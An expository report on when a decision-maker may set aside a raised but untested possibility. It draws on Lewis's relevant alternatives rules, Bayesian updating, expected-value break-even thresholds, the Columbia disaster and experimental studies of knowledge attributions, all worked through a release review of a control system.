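# Setting aside possibilities that have been raised: when a decision-maker may do so without evidence against them

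## The question, the terms and a worked example

Anyone who decides under uncertainty leaves most of what could happen out of their reasoning. A driver planning a route does not allow for a bridge collapsing that morning, and nobody faults the driver for it. The question is whether, and on what grounds, a decision-maker may still leave out such a possibility once someone has raised it and nobody present has evidence that it will not happen. Philosophers who study knowledge have argued over a version of this question since the 1970s. Decision theorists, courts and safety engineers each have their own versions, and their answers do not always agree.

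In this report, a *possibility* is a way things might be that would make a claim false or a plan fail. To *set aside* a possibility is to consider it and then, for whatever reason, leave it out of a decision. To *rule out* a possibility is to set it aside because evidence counts decisively against it. The *stakes* are how much is lost if someone sets aside a possibility that turns out to be real.

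Suppose a company has built an automatic control system, the tests have gone well, and a dozen people have met for a release review to decide whether customers should get it on Monday. One of them asks what would happen if two sensors disagreed just after a restart and the controller acted on the broken one's reading, so that the machine kept running when it should stop. This is a *failure scenario*, a possibility specific enough to assess, in which a system causes harm after release or start-up. Nobody has tested for it or seen it happen, and the chair has to decide whether to approve the release.

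One notorious meeting of this kind took place during the space shuttle *Columbia*'s last flight, in January 2003. Debris had struck the left wing during launch, and engineers raised the possibility that heat would burn through the damaged wing on the way home. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that the mission's managers heard on 24 January that the analysis was unfinished and much about the strike was uncertain, but that the engineers saw no safety-of-flight issue "in anything that we've looked at". Nobody had looked at the wing itself, and although engineers made three requests for pictures of it in orbit, NASA never obtained any. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, and its crew of seven died.

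### Two readings of "without evidence"

In the release review, one person is likely to say that there is no evidence for the scenario, and another that there is no evidence against it. Both can be right. The first means that nothing points towards the scenario: no incident, no odd log entry, no similar fault in an earlier model. The second means that nothing points away from it. A customer's complaint that nobody has followed up would be evidence for the scenario with none against it, while ten thousand restarts with mismatched sensors and no failure would be the reverse. The case at issue in the review is more awkward, because people seem to have neither kind of evidence.

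The more thoroughly people have looked for evidence for the scenario without finding any, the more reassured the chair may be. Statisticians have long complained that researchers forget this. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* repeats the complaint for the life sciences, where researchers still write "no effect" when they have only failed to detect one, perhaps because they had too few subjects. When a trial reports that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

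Statisticians use the rule of three to get a rough numerical answer. Suppose that a harm strikes each patient independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* patients in a row are unharmed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For samples of more than about thirty, this chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, so a clean record would then be surprising. At the usual 95% level of confidence, 300 patients without an incident therefore don't rule out a harm that strikes about one patient in a hundred.

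*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can suggest that harms nobody observed in the trials are more frequent than they really are. This happens because the rule uses only the number of patients. It leaves out what pharmacologists know about the drug and its chemical relatives, which may be most of what people know in a release review.

Georgi Gardiner's *Relevance and Risk* gives the example of Bertie, an experienced birdwatcher in Appalachia who sees a hawk and identifies it as red-shouldered. He can see three bands on its tail, so it is not a broad-winged hawk, which has one. A sceptic objects that it might be a sophisticated robot. Bertie has not tested for robots, but he has evidence against the suggestion because he knows a good deal about what flies over Appalachia, and that does not include lifelike robots. Newla, a beginner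 who never learned to count tail bands, cannot dismiss the suggestion that her bird is a broad-winged hawk. She has no test to appeal to, and her general knowledge does not help because broad-winged hawks are common there.

The same goes for the control system. Perhaps nobody has tried a restart with a broken sensor, but the engineers may know how often such sensors break, how the previous controller dealt with the fault over ten years of service, and whether the new one shares its design. All of that is evidence, and it may count heavily against the scenario. People too easily assume that there is no evidence against a scenario because nobody has tested for it.

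Background knowledge is only as reliable as the likeness between the old cases and the new one, though. At the *Columbia* meeting the chair, Linda Ham, asked whether pieces of this size had hit the shuttle before, and was told that the damage resembled damage from earlier flights. This was a natural appeal to background knowledge, but the specialists who studied the launch film had raised the alarm because the hit was so severe and came so late in the ascent. There was also some specific evidence of danger. A prediction tool named Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles themselves, but the engineers discounted this result because they believed the tool overstated damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board sets out their reasons, which were not silly.

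Having no evidence at all against a possibility is therefore less common than it sounds. The chair usually has some general evidence against a scenario but none specific to it, and faces a dispute about how far the general evidence applies.

### Knowing, acting and calculating

The chair might ask the meeting any of three questions. Can we still say we know that the system is safe? May we act as if it is? May we leave the scenario out of the calculation? People often treat these as one question, and much confusion comes from answering one with an argument that applies to another.

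A person can reasonably act on something without knowing it, or know it without being justified in acting on it. In *Elusive knowledge*, the philosopher David Lewis (1996) argues that knowledge depends on which possibilities people are ignoring. He holds that the owner of a lottery ticket does not know that it will lose, however long the odds. Yet the owner would be foolish to give up a job on the strength of the ticket, and so should act as if it will lose even without knowing that it will. Lewis makes a similar point about juries. How strongly jurors should believe in the defendant's guilt and whether they should vote to convict matter more to them than whether anyone can truly say that they "know" the defendant is guilty.

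For the other direction, Gardiner adapts a well-known pair of cases. Loren and Hiram each drive past a bank on a Friday, see a long queue, and plan to come back on Saturday. Each remembers seeing customers there on a Saturday six months ago. Waiting carries little risk for Loren, whose rent is due in two weeks. Hiram's rent is due on Saturday, and he may face eviction if his pay does not reach the account in time. Although their evidence is identical, Loren does nothing wrong by driving on, while Hiram plausibly makes a mistake. Some philosophers accept that verdict about what the two should *do* but hold that if Loren knows the bank will be open, Hiram knows it too. On that view, a meeting that has agreed to say "we know it's safe" has not yet settled whether to release.

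Leaving a scenario out of the calculation is different from acting despite it. A chair who considers the sensor fault, finds it very improbable and releases the system has acted despite the scenario without omitting it. A chair may also omit something quite probable. If a power cut next week would cost the company the same whether or not it had released the system, the chair can leave the power cut out because it doesn't affect the comparison. Improbability is therefore only one of several grounds for omission, and the decision to act does not depend on omitting anything. The article *Rational decision making in medicine* explains that evidence comes in degrees but a doctor either treats or does not, so there has to be a threshold at which the evidence is enough to treat.

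This report concerns only possibilities that somebody has considered. A possibility that nobody thought of is also missing from the decision, but nobody set it aside, and nobody can give a ground for leaving it out. Both can happen in the same case. While some engineers worried about *Columbia*'s wing burning through, others at NASA who heard about the strike never considered that the shuttle might break up. They concentrated on the landing, and one of them, Robert Daugherty, simulated a touchdown with two flat tyres. This was careful work on a scenario that somebody had raised, but it was no use against the one that occurred. In the release review, once someone has described the sensor fault, the chair can no longer say that nobody thought of it. Whether the mention gives the chair any further reason to consider the fault is a separate question.

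### Degrees of belief and expected value

Deciding when a possibility is improbable enough to set aside requires a way to measure belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard account. A person's confidence in a claim is a number between 0 and 1. If a set of possibilities covers every case and no two can both be true, their numbers must add up to 1. The *prior probability* of a possibility is the number a person gives it before counting new evidence. After getting the evidence, the person sets the number for every possibility that conflicts with it to zero and multiplies the rest by the same factor so that they again add up to 1.

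Suppose the engineers are initially 1% confident that the sensor fault is real. They devise a test that would expose a real fault nine times in ten and never gives a false alarm. Before the test there are three possibilities: the fault is real and the test exposes it (0.9%), the fault is real and the test misses it (0.1%), or there is no fault (99%). The test comes back clean. This rules out the first possibility, and the other two, which total 99.1%, scale up to 100%, so confidence in the fault drops to about 0.101%. If the test could expose a real fault only one time in ten, a clean result would lower confidence only to about 0.9%. If nobody runs a test, the engineers have no new evidence, and their confidence should stay at 1%.

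The probability of an untested scenario therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, and Bayesians disagree about where priors should come from. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is consistent with the person's other degrees of belief. Objective Bayesians add, roughly, that one should spread confidence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Applying that advice crudely to the two options "it fails like this" and "it does not" would give the sensor fault a probability of 50%, which no engineer would accept. The engineer's background knowledge is the reason not to spread confidence evenly. But two competent engineers with somewhat different experience may still arrive at priors of 1% and 0.01%, and there is no test result to bring their estimates closer.

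What to do depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are, as well as on how probable they are. The *expected value* of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 60%. Walking dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. The walker therefore needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as which is worse.

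### The release example

The release decision can be put in the same form. If the company releases the system and all goes well, it gains 1 unit of value. If it releases the system and the failure scenario is real, it loses 1,000. If it waits, it gets 0 either way. Write *p* for the probability that the scenario is real. The expected value of releasing is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1,000) = 1 − 1,001*p*.

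Waiting is worth 0, so the two options tie when 1,001*p* = 1. This gives a *break-even probability* of 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Releasing has the higher expected value when *p* is below this, and waiting does when *p* is above it.

| Probability that the scenario is real | Expected value of releasing | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (scenario left out) | 1 | Release |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | Release |
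| 0.1% | −0.001 | Wait, by almost nothing |
| 1% | −9.01 | Wait |

Doctors have used the same arithmetic for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a formula by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer for the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. The formula is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. In the company's case, waiting corresponds to treatment, so *B* is the 1,000 units the company avoids losing if the scenario is real, and *H* is the 1 unit it forgoes if the scenario is not real. The formula again gives 1/1,001.

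If the chair leaves the scenario out, the calculation treats *p* as zero, as in the top row of the table. If the true figure is 0.01%, the omission slightly changes the expected value but doesn't change the decision. If it is 1%, the omission makes a bad bet look good. The disagreement between the two engineers who put the fault at 1% and 0.01% therefore matters, because the break-even point lies between their estimates. Even after one good test lowers the 1% prior to 0.101%, the probability is still slightly too high to break even.

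Testing can close the gap, but at these stakes it takes a lot of testing. By the rule of three, an upper limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trials, and each trial would have to reproduce the conditions of the scenario and stand in for a whole period of service. A thousand ordinary restarts with healthy sensors would not count towards the total. (The rule also limits a frequency rather than a degree of belief, so it is a guide to the size of the task and no more.)

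The example is simpler than any real review. It assumes that the chair should maximise expected value. This is the prevailing view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four standing challenges to it. Two of them bear on the release: people may have no precise probability to use, and they may reasonably dislike risk more than an average allows for. The example also assumes that the chair can learn nothing more before Monday and that waiting has no downside, though it often has one. If customers are meanwhile running an older and worse system, so that waiting loses 1 unit, the break-even probability doubles to 2 in 1,001. A chair who ignores that loss will hold back some releases that ought to go ahead.

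## Whether mentioning a possibility makes it count

Before an engineer described the sensor fault, the people at the release review could have said they knew the system was safe, and nobody would have objected. She presented no test result or incident report, yet it would now sound strange for the chair to say "we know it's safe, though we can't exclude that". Lewis's explanation is that once the meeting is thinking about the fault and cannot eliminate it, the claim to know is false. Many philosophers think this makes knowledge far too easy to lose, and several have proposed other accounts of when a possibility counts.

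### Knowing and properly ignoring

Lewis starts from two convictions that seem to conflict. People know a great deal, yet it sounds contradictory to say that someone knows a thing but has not eliminated every way of being wrong about it. Anyone with a little imagination can find ways of being wrong everywhere, such as hallucinogens in the tap water. To reconcile the two convictions, Lewis proposes that a person knows a claim if and only if the person's evidence eliminates every possibility in which the claim is false, except those that we are properly ignoring. "We" are the people having the conversation, whether or not the person is among them. Philosophers call the possibilities that the evidence must eliminate *relevant alternatives*.

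The exception relies on the way people ordinarily use "every". Someone who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round, means only the group's own glasses. Evidence eliminates a possibility, in Lewis's strict sense, only if the person's experiences and memories would have been different had the possibility been real. An engineer who has watched a thousand clean restarts with healthy sensors would have seen the same thing if the controller mishandled broken sensors. Her evidence therefore does not eliminate that fault, no matter how improbable it makes the fault. Most of what people know must then depend on the exception, and Lewis gives rules for when it applies.

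Some of the rules prohibit ignoring certain possibilities. Under the Rule of Actuality, nobody can properly ignore the possibility that is in fact real. If the controller has the fault, the meeting does not know that the system is safe, however careful everyone has been. This rule does not help the chair, who cannot tell whether the fault is real. Under the Rule of Belief, nobody can properly ignore a possibility that they believe, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree, and that threshold may depend on the stakes. The Rule of Resemblance extends the ban to any possibility that saliently resembles one we cannot properly ignore. Under this rule, the owner of a lottery ticket does not know that it will lose, because one of the tickets is going to win and each ticket's winning is much like any other's.

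Other rules let people take things for granted. Under the Rule of Reliability, they may presume that perception, memory and other people's testimony are working properly in the case at hand. Two Rules of Method let them presume that a sample is representative and that the best explanation of their evidence is the true one. Under the Rule of Conservatism, they may ignore whatever the people around them normally ignore, provided that this habit is common knowledge. In the release review, these rules would permit many unspoken assumptions, such as that the test equipment recorded what happened and that the test units resemble the ones customers will get. But Lewis makes these permissions provisional, so a prohibition can override any of them.

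### The Rule of Attention

The last rule has caused the trouble. If the people in a conversation are attending to a possibility, they are not ignoring it, and so they are not properly ignoring it. The possibility is therefore a relevant alternative for them, however far-fetched it is and even if they could have properly ignored it on another occasion. Lewis calls this "more a triviality than a rule" because it follows from the wording of his definition, which makes an exception only for possibilities that we *are* properly ignoring, not for those that we merely *could* have properly ignored.

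Given the triviality and the demanding sense of "eliminate", "we know it's safe" becomes false in that room once the engineer mentions the sensor fault and the chair thinks about it, because the evidence does not eliminate it. The same would have happened if she had mentioned a deceiving demon. An hour earlier, the same words might have been true. Lewis accepts these drastic results, and says of a man who is clever at thinking up far-fetched possibilities that he "would have known more, had he been less imaginative."

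Knowledge survives a change of attention better when it depends less on ignoring possibilities. Lewis looks round his study, does not see his cat Possum, and concludes that Possum is not there. He has not opened the desk drawers, but in many conversations he can still truly claim to know that the cat is elsewhere, because he is properly ignoring the possibility that Possum jumped into an open drawer and got shut in. If he had searched the drawers, he would know it *better*, because his knowledge would rest more on eliminating possibilities and less on ignoring them. It would also be more likely to last once somebody asked about the drawers. Similarly, if a company tests restarts with mismatched sensors before the review, its claim to know can withstand the engineer's question.

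Lewis thinks a group may be unable to dismiss a possibility once someone has raised it, if that person persists. But suppose a guest suggests suspecting the butler, believing that he has a criminal record, and then learns that the record belonged to the previous butler. Everyone would now prefer to drop the subject. They tacitly agree to talk as if they were ignoring the butler, and before long they really are. A barrister who raises a far-fetched possibility for the defence is harder to deal with, because the barrister wants the jurors to keep thinking about it. The jurors may still have good reason to ignore it. At first they would only be pretending to ignore it or deceiving themselves, though they might come to ignore it genuinely. In the meantime, there may be no definite answer to whether they know.

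The discovery that the guest had made a mistake clears the butler. The later agreement to drop the subject is reasonable only because of that discovery. Similarly, the meeting could set aside the sensor fault if the engineer at the review had misread a data sheet, but not simply because the chair wished the engineer had kept quiet.

Lewis expects some readers to reject the rule. They will want to reword the exception to cover possibilities we could properly have ignored, so that attending to a far-fetched possibility could never make it relevant. He does not claim to refute them, and calls the disagreement a "standoff". He designed his rule to explain why a sceptic's argument seems irresistible while one is listening to it, so people who never find it irresistible do not need the explanation.

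He also seems unable to keep to the rule himself. He imagines two philosophers walking in the bush and discussing far-fetched errors, who still know where they are and where they are going. He explains this by saying that people think in compartments. The part of the mind that does philosophy loses the knowledge, but the part that finds the way keeps it, and a person knows whatever any one compartment knows. Spectre (2018), in *Compartmentalized Knowledge*, argues that this gives up the main idea, because a person can then attend to a sceptical possibility and still know that it is false. Spectre also finds it hard to reconcile the rule with another of the examples, in which jurors properly ignore the possibility that a marvellously trained dog fired the fatal shot.

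Lewis's earlier point about jurors matters more for the chair. The Rule of Attention does not affect how strongly they should believe in the defendant's guilt or how they should vote. Suppose that the chair had already allowed for the sensor fault at a probability of 0.01%, and that the engineer's question adds no information. The probability is still 0.01%, and releasing the system is still the better option. The only change is that the chair can no longer truly say "we know". Lewis says that the serious business of science is eliminating possibilities and revising beliefs in response, and that talk of knowledge is a quick and sloppy way of reporting the results.

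Whether the word "know" applies would matter more if acting properly required knowledge. Some philosophers hold that people may use a claim as a reason for action only if they know it, and Gardiner lists several defenders of such links between knowledge and action. Anyone who accepted both such a link and the Rule of Attention would have to conclude that a colleague could make any release improper by mentioning a demon. It seems better to give up one of the two.

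### Hearing a possibility without taking it seriously

"Ignore" can mean either failing to notice something or noticing it and carrying on anyway, and much of the resistance to the rule depends on the difference. According to *Possibilities regained* (Piazza and Dolcini, 2015), people in Macau complain that taxi drivers ignore their raised hands. They mean that the drivers see the hands and don't stop.

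In *Presuppositional Epistemic Contextualism and the Problem of Known Presuppositions*, Blome-Tillmann bases a replacement rule on this second sense. Under his Rule of Presupposition, nobody can properly ignore a possibility that is compatible with what the speakers take for granted in their conversation. If people at the meeting hear about the demon but still take it for granted that there isn't one, the remark doesn't threaten anyone's knowledge. Since people can partly choose what to take for granted, they have some control over whether a remark limits what they can claim to know.

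Blome-Tillmann has an answer to the worry that the chair could protect the claim to know simply by declining to take the engineer seriously. His rule can only add relevant possibilities, never remove them, and the Rules of Actuality and Belief still apply. If the engineers ought to give the sensor fault a substantial degree of belief, it remains relevant whatever the chair takes for granted. The answer works, but it leaves the important question to the Rule of Belief. Whether the chair may dismiss the fault depends on how probable the people in the room ought to think it, and studying their presuppositions will not settle that.

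Blome-Tillmann also found a counterexample to his own rule. Like Hiram, Hannah sees a queue at the bank on a Friday and needs to deposit her pay by Saturday. Her wife reminds her that banks change their hours, but she takes the risk, comes back the next morning and finds the bank open. At dinner that evening she admits to a friend that she had not known it would be open. Her admission seems true. But everybody at the table now takes it for granted that the bank was open, because they know it was. The possibility that it was closed because it had changed its hours conflicts with what they take for granted, so the rule does not make that possibility relevant. The theory therefore implies that Hannah is wrong and did know. The Rule of Attention gets this case right, because the diners are attending to the possibility. Blome-Tillmann does not return to that rule, because he thinks it gets too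 many other cases wrong. He instead proposes a further rule about ignoring possibilities on the basis of evidence.

A company can easily end up in Hannah's position. If it releases the controller without testing for the sensor fault and a year passes without an accident, someone at the next review may well say the company knew all along that the controller was safe, when it may only have been lucky.

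Gardiner asks when a person's evidence is good enough to act on, not what knowledge requires. She pictures possibilities of error as lying at different distances, with a threshold beyond which one may disregard them. Greater stakes push the threshold outwards, but a passing mention or thought does not. Loren may still drive past the bank if a passenger remarks that banks sometimes change their hours. Hiram has more to check than Loren does, but he need not check for evil demons merely because one has crossed his mind. Otherwise, Gardiner argues, whether someone's evidence was good enough to act on would depend on accidents of conversation. Because her claim is about action, a person could accept it and still agree with Lewis about the word "know".

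A remark can still matter on this view if it carries evidence. If the passengers insist that this branch closes on Saturdays, and they seem competent, the driver can't disregard what they say. How remote a possibility is also depends on how often people make that kind of mistake and what a profession normally checks. A grief counsellor can accept that a child died in a trampoline accident, while a police investigator has to consider whether a parent killed the child.

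Gardiner has another objection to tying relevance to what people happen to be considering, which she directs at Sarah Moss. Moss discusses a consultant who visits an office where almost all the women employees are administrative assistants, sees a woman, and concludes that she is one too. Moss holds that he ought to keep in mind that this woman may be an exception, and that doing so makes the possibility relevant, so he does not know that she is an assistant. But a consultant who never considers the possibility does not face this obstacle to knowing. The same objection counts against the Rule of Attention. If two teams had the same evidence and the same safe controller, the team that discussed a remote fault would know less than the team that never thought of it. The Rule of Belief partly answers the objection, because a fault that both teams ought to take seriously is relevant for both,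 but it does not help with remote faults.

Gardiner also gives the chair some idea of when to stop checking. Any possibility divides into narrower ones. For example, Bertie's view of the tail eliminates an ordinary red-tailed hawk but not one with painted feathers. Gardiner counts a possibility as *addressed* when the evidence eliminates some of the narrower possibilities within it and the rest lie beyond the threshold. A good test of restarts might eliminate every ordinary version of the sensor fault and leave only a version that also makes the test equipment give false readings. The chair may then disregard that version if it is remote enough. Gardiner does not say how remote it must be. Her framework is compatible with several accounts of remoteness, and a chair who adopted it would still have to choose one.

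Piazza and Dolcini propose a Rule of Discovery, under which attention makes a possibility relevant only if somebody has discovered it, rather than invented it. Visitors looking at a zebra in a zoo discover a possibility if they learn that the management has replaced some of its zebras with painted mules to save money. Harold invents one if Anna repeats a temperature she heard on the radio and he asks her to consider that a stranger slipped into the studio and read out a forecast of his own. The same possibility can be an invention when one person raises it and a discovery when another does. In a story they adapt from Isaac Singer, Gimpel comes home to find a man asleep beside his wife, Elka. If Elka suggests that he hallucinated the man, he can hear her out and still know what he saw. If the rabbi suggests it, having heard from Elka that Gimpel suffers from hallucinations, Gimpel has to answer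 him.

The distinction is useful against people who raise doubts in bad faith. Piazza and Dolcini recall that in the 1950s a committee of tobacco manufacturers used the argument that scientists did not know that smoking causes cancer, because they had not ruled out a gene that causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. But the origin of an idea is a poor guide to whether it is true, since an engineer who invents a fault may happen to describe a real one.

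It can also be hard to tell a discovered possibility from an invented one. Piazza and Dolcini count a possibility as discovered when it comes from reconsidering old information, as when a host remembers that a guest is allergic to buckwheat and wonders about the cake. The engineer's scenario is a discovery if she remembers how similar sensors behaved in an older product, but they would presumably call it an invention if she can give no reason for it. The chair therefore needs to ask her where the idea came from.

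Sometimes a question should lead people to revise a probability even though it brings no new evidence. John shakes his old piggy bank, hears no coins and concludes that there is no money in it. A friend then asks about banknotes. Piazza and Dolcini use the case to illustrate the Rule of Attention, but John has also made a mistake. He already knew that money can be made of paper and that paper does not clink, but he had not considered what this meant for the piggy bank. His degrees of belief should have covered every possibility, and they left one out. Similarly, if nobody at the review had allowed for mismatched sensors in any form, the engineer's question reveals an omission, and they should probably lower their estimate that the system is safe. If they had already allowed for sensor faults in general, the estimate may not need to change.

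### Whether the evidence does all the work

The proposals so far agree that some possibilities are irrelevant but disagree about which. Vogel (1999), in *The New Relevant Alternatives Theory*, doubts that philosophers need the category. Fred Dretske had claimed that an ordinary zoo visitor looking at a zebra has no evidence that it is not a cleverly painted mule, and knows that it is a zebra only because the mule is an irrelevant alternative. Vogel replies that the visitor has plenty of evidence, because zoos are supposed to show genuine animals and painting a mule would take a lot of effort for no apparent purpose. Given that evidence, calling the mule irrelevant adds nothing. Bertie's knowledge of Appalachian birds was likewise evidence against the robot hawk.

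Vogel offers a counterexample to the idea that vivid mention destroys knowledge. Someone has emptied a bank vault without using force. Only the president and the treasurer know the combination, and the president was in surgery at the time. The treasurer's lawyer suggests that the night watchman, on his rounds, dialled the right combination by luck. Vogel thinks the jurors know this did not happen, even though they have just heard it described. Similarly, he thinks someone can wonder before a tournament whether all sixty golfers will get a hole-in-one at the same difficult hole and still know that they won't. Lewis would have to say that the jurors stopped knowing when the lawyer spoke, which returns the argument to the standoff. The Rule of Presupposition handles the case better, as long as the jurors still take it for granted that the watchman had no such luck.

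Another complaint is that the theory makes it too easy to ignore possibilities. Margaret examines a great many emeralds, finds them all green and comes to know that all emeralds are green. Her observations do not strictly exclude a yellow one that nobody will ever see, so a defender of the theory has to call that possibility irrelevant. Vogel asks why, if Margaret needs no evidence against it, her friend Annie should need any. Annie has never looked at an emerald and simply assumes that there are no unseen yellow ones. Lihoreau (2008), in *Relevant alternatives contextualism and ordinary contingent knowledge*, gives a similar case. A man on the other side of the world, whom you have never heard of, had oysters for lunch. You are ignoring every possibility in which he ate something else, and no other rule forbids this, so you seem to know what he ate.

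Lewis grants that someone can know something purely by ignoring a possibility, but says that nobody can claim such knowledge, because mentioning the possibility means no longer ignoring it. This is an odd view of knowledge, though it fits the earlier point that never having thought of a fault is not a reason to leave it out.

Vogel also objects to defining an irrelevant possibility as one that is improbable enough. Suppose that the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the sensor fault has a probability of 1 in 100, and a cosmic ray that corrupts the controller's memory has a probability of 1 in a million. The cosmic ray alone is below the threshold. But "either the sensor fault or the cosmic ray" has a probability of at least 1 in 100, so the engineers need good evidence against it. Good evidence that neither will happen is presumably also good evidence that the cosmic ray won't, so the engineers need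 evidence against the cosmic ray even though it is below the threshold.

Lewis can block this argument because he does not count "either this or that" as a single possibility when his rules treat its two halves differently. The engineers would have to consider the sensor fault and the cosmic ray separately. That restriction is reasonable, but it means that anyone who uses a threshold must first decide how finely to divide up what could go wrong.

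The objection that matters most for the release review is a dilemma. If people have some reason to think a possibility improbable, that reason entitles them to reject it, and the label "irrelevant" is superfluous. If they have no such reason, Vogel asks why they should not give the possibility at least a middling probability, which would make it relevant under the Rule of Belief. Vogel counts any reason for a belief as "evidence", so the previous controller's service record would count. If the meeting had no evidence even in this broad sense, no theory of relevance would make it safe to treat the fault as improbable.

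### What people say once an error has come up

These arguments depend heavily on what sounds right to philosophers, so experimenters have asked other people. In *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed*, Schaffer and Knobe (2012) had participants read a version of the bank story and rate the statement that Hannah knows the bank will be open on Saturday, on a scale from 1 to 7. *On the Cognitive Bases of Knowledge Ascriptions* gives the average ratings as 3.05 when the story made a way for her to be wrong stand out and 5.54 in the control version, where it did not.

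*On the Cognitive Bases of Knowledge Ascriptions* also points out two problems. The stakes may have differed between the versions, and the one with the salient error was more complicated and put more strain on working memory. The worry about stakes is fair, since Dinges (2020), in *Knowledge and non-traditional factors*, notes that people are also less inclined to ascribe knowledge when it is important to be right. But other studies support the result. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel used eight stories that each contained a salient possibility of error, and on average only 39.8% of participants said the character knew (33.9% without one unusual story). In FORRT's atlas of replications, the page on *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed* lists two successful replications of the bank study, from 2017 and 2018, although both entries may describe the same rerun.

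Researchers disagree more about the explanation. Lewis would expect the result, because on his view the meaning of "know" shifts when a possible error comes to mind. Nagel suggests instead that readers project their own state of mind onto Hannah. Because they have just been thinking about how she could be wrong, they judge her as if she had been thinking about it too. Alexander, Gonnerman and Waterman (2014), in *Salience and Epistemic Egocentrism*, ran a series of studies to test this suggestion. *Knowledge, belief, and egocentric bias* reviews research on egocentric bias in children and adults and argues that the bias is ill-suited to explain the difficult cases.

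Two further findings weaken the case for Lewis's explanation. *Knowledge in and out of Contrast* reports a similar effect on judgments about what someone *believes*, so a theory about the word "know" alone would leave part of the pattern unexplained. *Error possibility contextualism and bias* confirms that drawing attention to possible errors sometimes makes people less ready to say that someone knows something, but finds that it does so in ways that fit a single, fixed meaning of "know".

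These results don't show what Hannah ought to do, because the participants rated only what she knows. A lower rating might be a sensible correction, like John's second thoughts about the piggy bank, or it might be a bias, and the averages would look the same either way. To tell which it is, an experimenter could fix the probability of the error in advance, tell everyone what it is, and see whether mentioning the error still changed how much people would bet. For now, the chair can expect colleagues to be less willing to say "we know it's safe" after the engineer has spoken, but should not treat their reluctance as a measure of how likely the fault is.

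## What gives a reason to take a possibility seriously

Colleagues' reluctance to say "we know it's safe" doesn't show how likely the sensor fault is, so the chair needs better grounds and can start by asking the engineer why she thinks the fault could happen. Suppose she replies that she has no particular reason, but that nobody has shown it can't. Several philosophers would say that the meeting has nothing to answer until she gives a reason. Without some such rule, a review might never end. But in safety work, people often have no reason for suspicion only because nobody has looked for one.

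### Who owes a reason

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave the best-known version of this view in his essay "Other Minds" (1946). A man says that there is a goldfinch in the garden, and that he can tell by its red head. Someone objects that this isn't enough, because woodpeckers have red heads too. The objection is fair because it gives a specific alternative that fits the evidence, and the man can answer it by describing the markings around the bird's eyes. But Austin thinks it is silly, even outrageous, to keep saying "that's not enough" without being prepared to say what is lacking. He adds that "enough is enough: it doesn't mean everything", so the man doesn't have to show that the goldfinch isn't stuffed.

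*The Special Reasons Requirement and Cartesian Skepticism* reads this passage as requiring that a challenge be specific and that it matter for present purposes. Whether the bird is stuffed makes little difference to a casual remark about the garden, though it would matter in a taxidermist's shop. The engineer's question meets both requirements, since she has described a particular failure at a meeting held to consider failures. But Austin also says that a doubt about whether something is real needs a "special basis", and so far the engineer has given no reason to think the failure will happen.

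*Austin's Way with Skepticism Revisited* (2022) sets out an obvious objection as a short argument. The man doesn't know that the bird is not a stuffed goldfinch. If he doesn't know that, he doesn't know that it is a goldfinch. So he doesn't know that it is a goldfinch. Longworth (2016), in *Enough is Enough*, replies that Austin was describing only one requirement of knowledge, the ability to answer reasonable challenges. A person could answer all of them and still not know. On this reading, the chair can use Austin's rule to decide which questions deserve an answer, but the lack of a good question doesn't make the controller any safer.

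The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a related complaint much earlier, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), where he rejected Descartes's advice to begin philosophy by doubting everything. He argued that people begin with the beliefs they already have and come to doubt one of them when they find a positive reason to, and that any other doubt is pretence. An example he gives elsewhere suggests how to tell real doubt from pretended doubt. Someone who is perfectly confident that an insurance company will honour its promises will pay a certain sum for a policy, but someone who thinks the company might fail will pay less. Similarly, the chair might ask the engineer whether she would delay her own next project by a week to have the fault tested. Her answer would show whether she really doubts that the system is safe, though not whether her doubt is justified.

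Confidence is no better a guide. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce says that people are entirely satisfied once they reach a firm belief, whether it is true or false. So everyone at a meeting can be free of real doubt about a controller that is going to fail. Schoenfield (2022) lists several sources of doubt: disagreement, sceptical arguments, evidence that one formed a belief badly, and the mere salience of a possible error. Sometimes doubt has no apparent source. She argues that reasoning aimed at the truth cannot settle whether to defer to doubt on a given occasion. If she is right, the chair can't expect an argument to settle whether to defer to the unease in the room. The chair can still usefully ask what caused it, because only some of these causes are evidence about the controller.

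Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his posthumous *On Certainty* (1969), added that a doubt makes sense only if people leave other things undoubted. He compared these to the hinges on which a door turns. If the engineers doubted the sensors, the clock, the test equipment and their own notes all at once, they could learn nothing about the sensor fault from any result. Hawke (2023), in *Relevant Alternatives and Missed Clues*, describes a later version that he credits to Crispin Wright. On this version, rational inquiry is possible only if certain claims hold, such as that the senses are generally reliable, so people may rightly ignore the possibility that these claims are false, even though no evidence excludes it.

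This defence covers fewer cases than a decision-maker short of time might want. People have to trust their senses to investigate anything, but they can easily investigate a controller without assuming that its sensors agree. Things that everybody takes for granted can also turn out to be false. Wittgenstein mentioned the impossibility of getting to the moon as a belief that he and everyone around him shared, but people first landed there the year his book came out.

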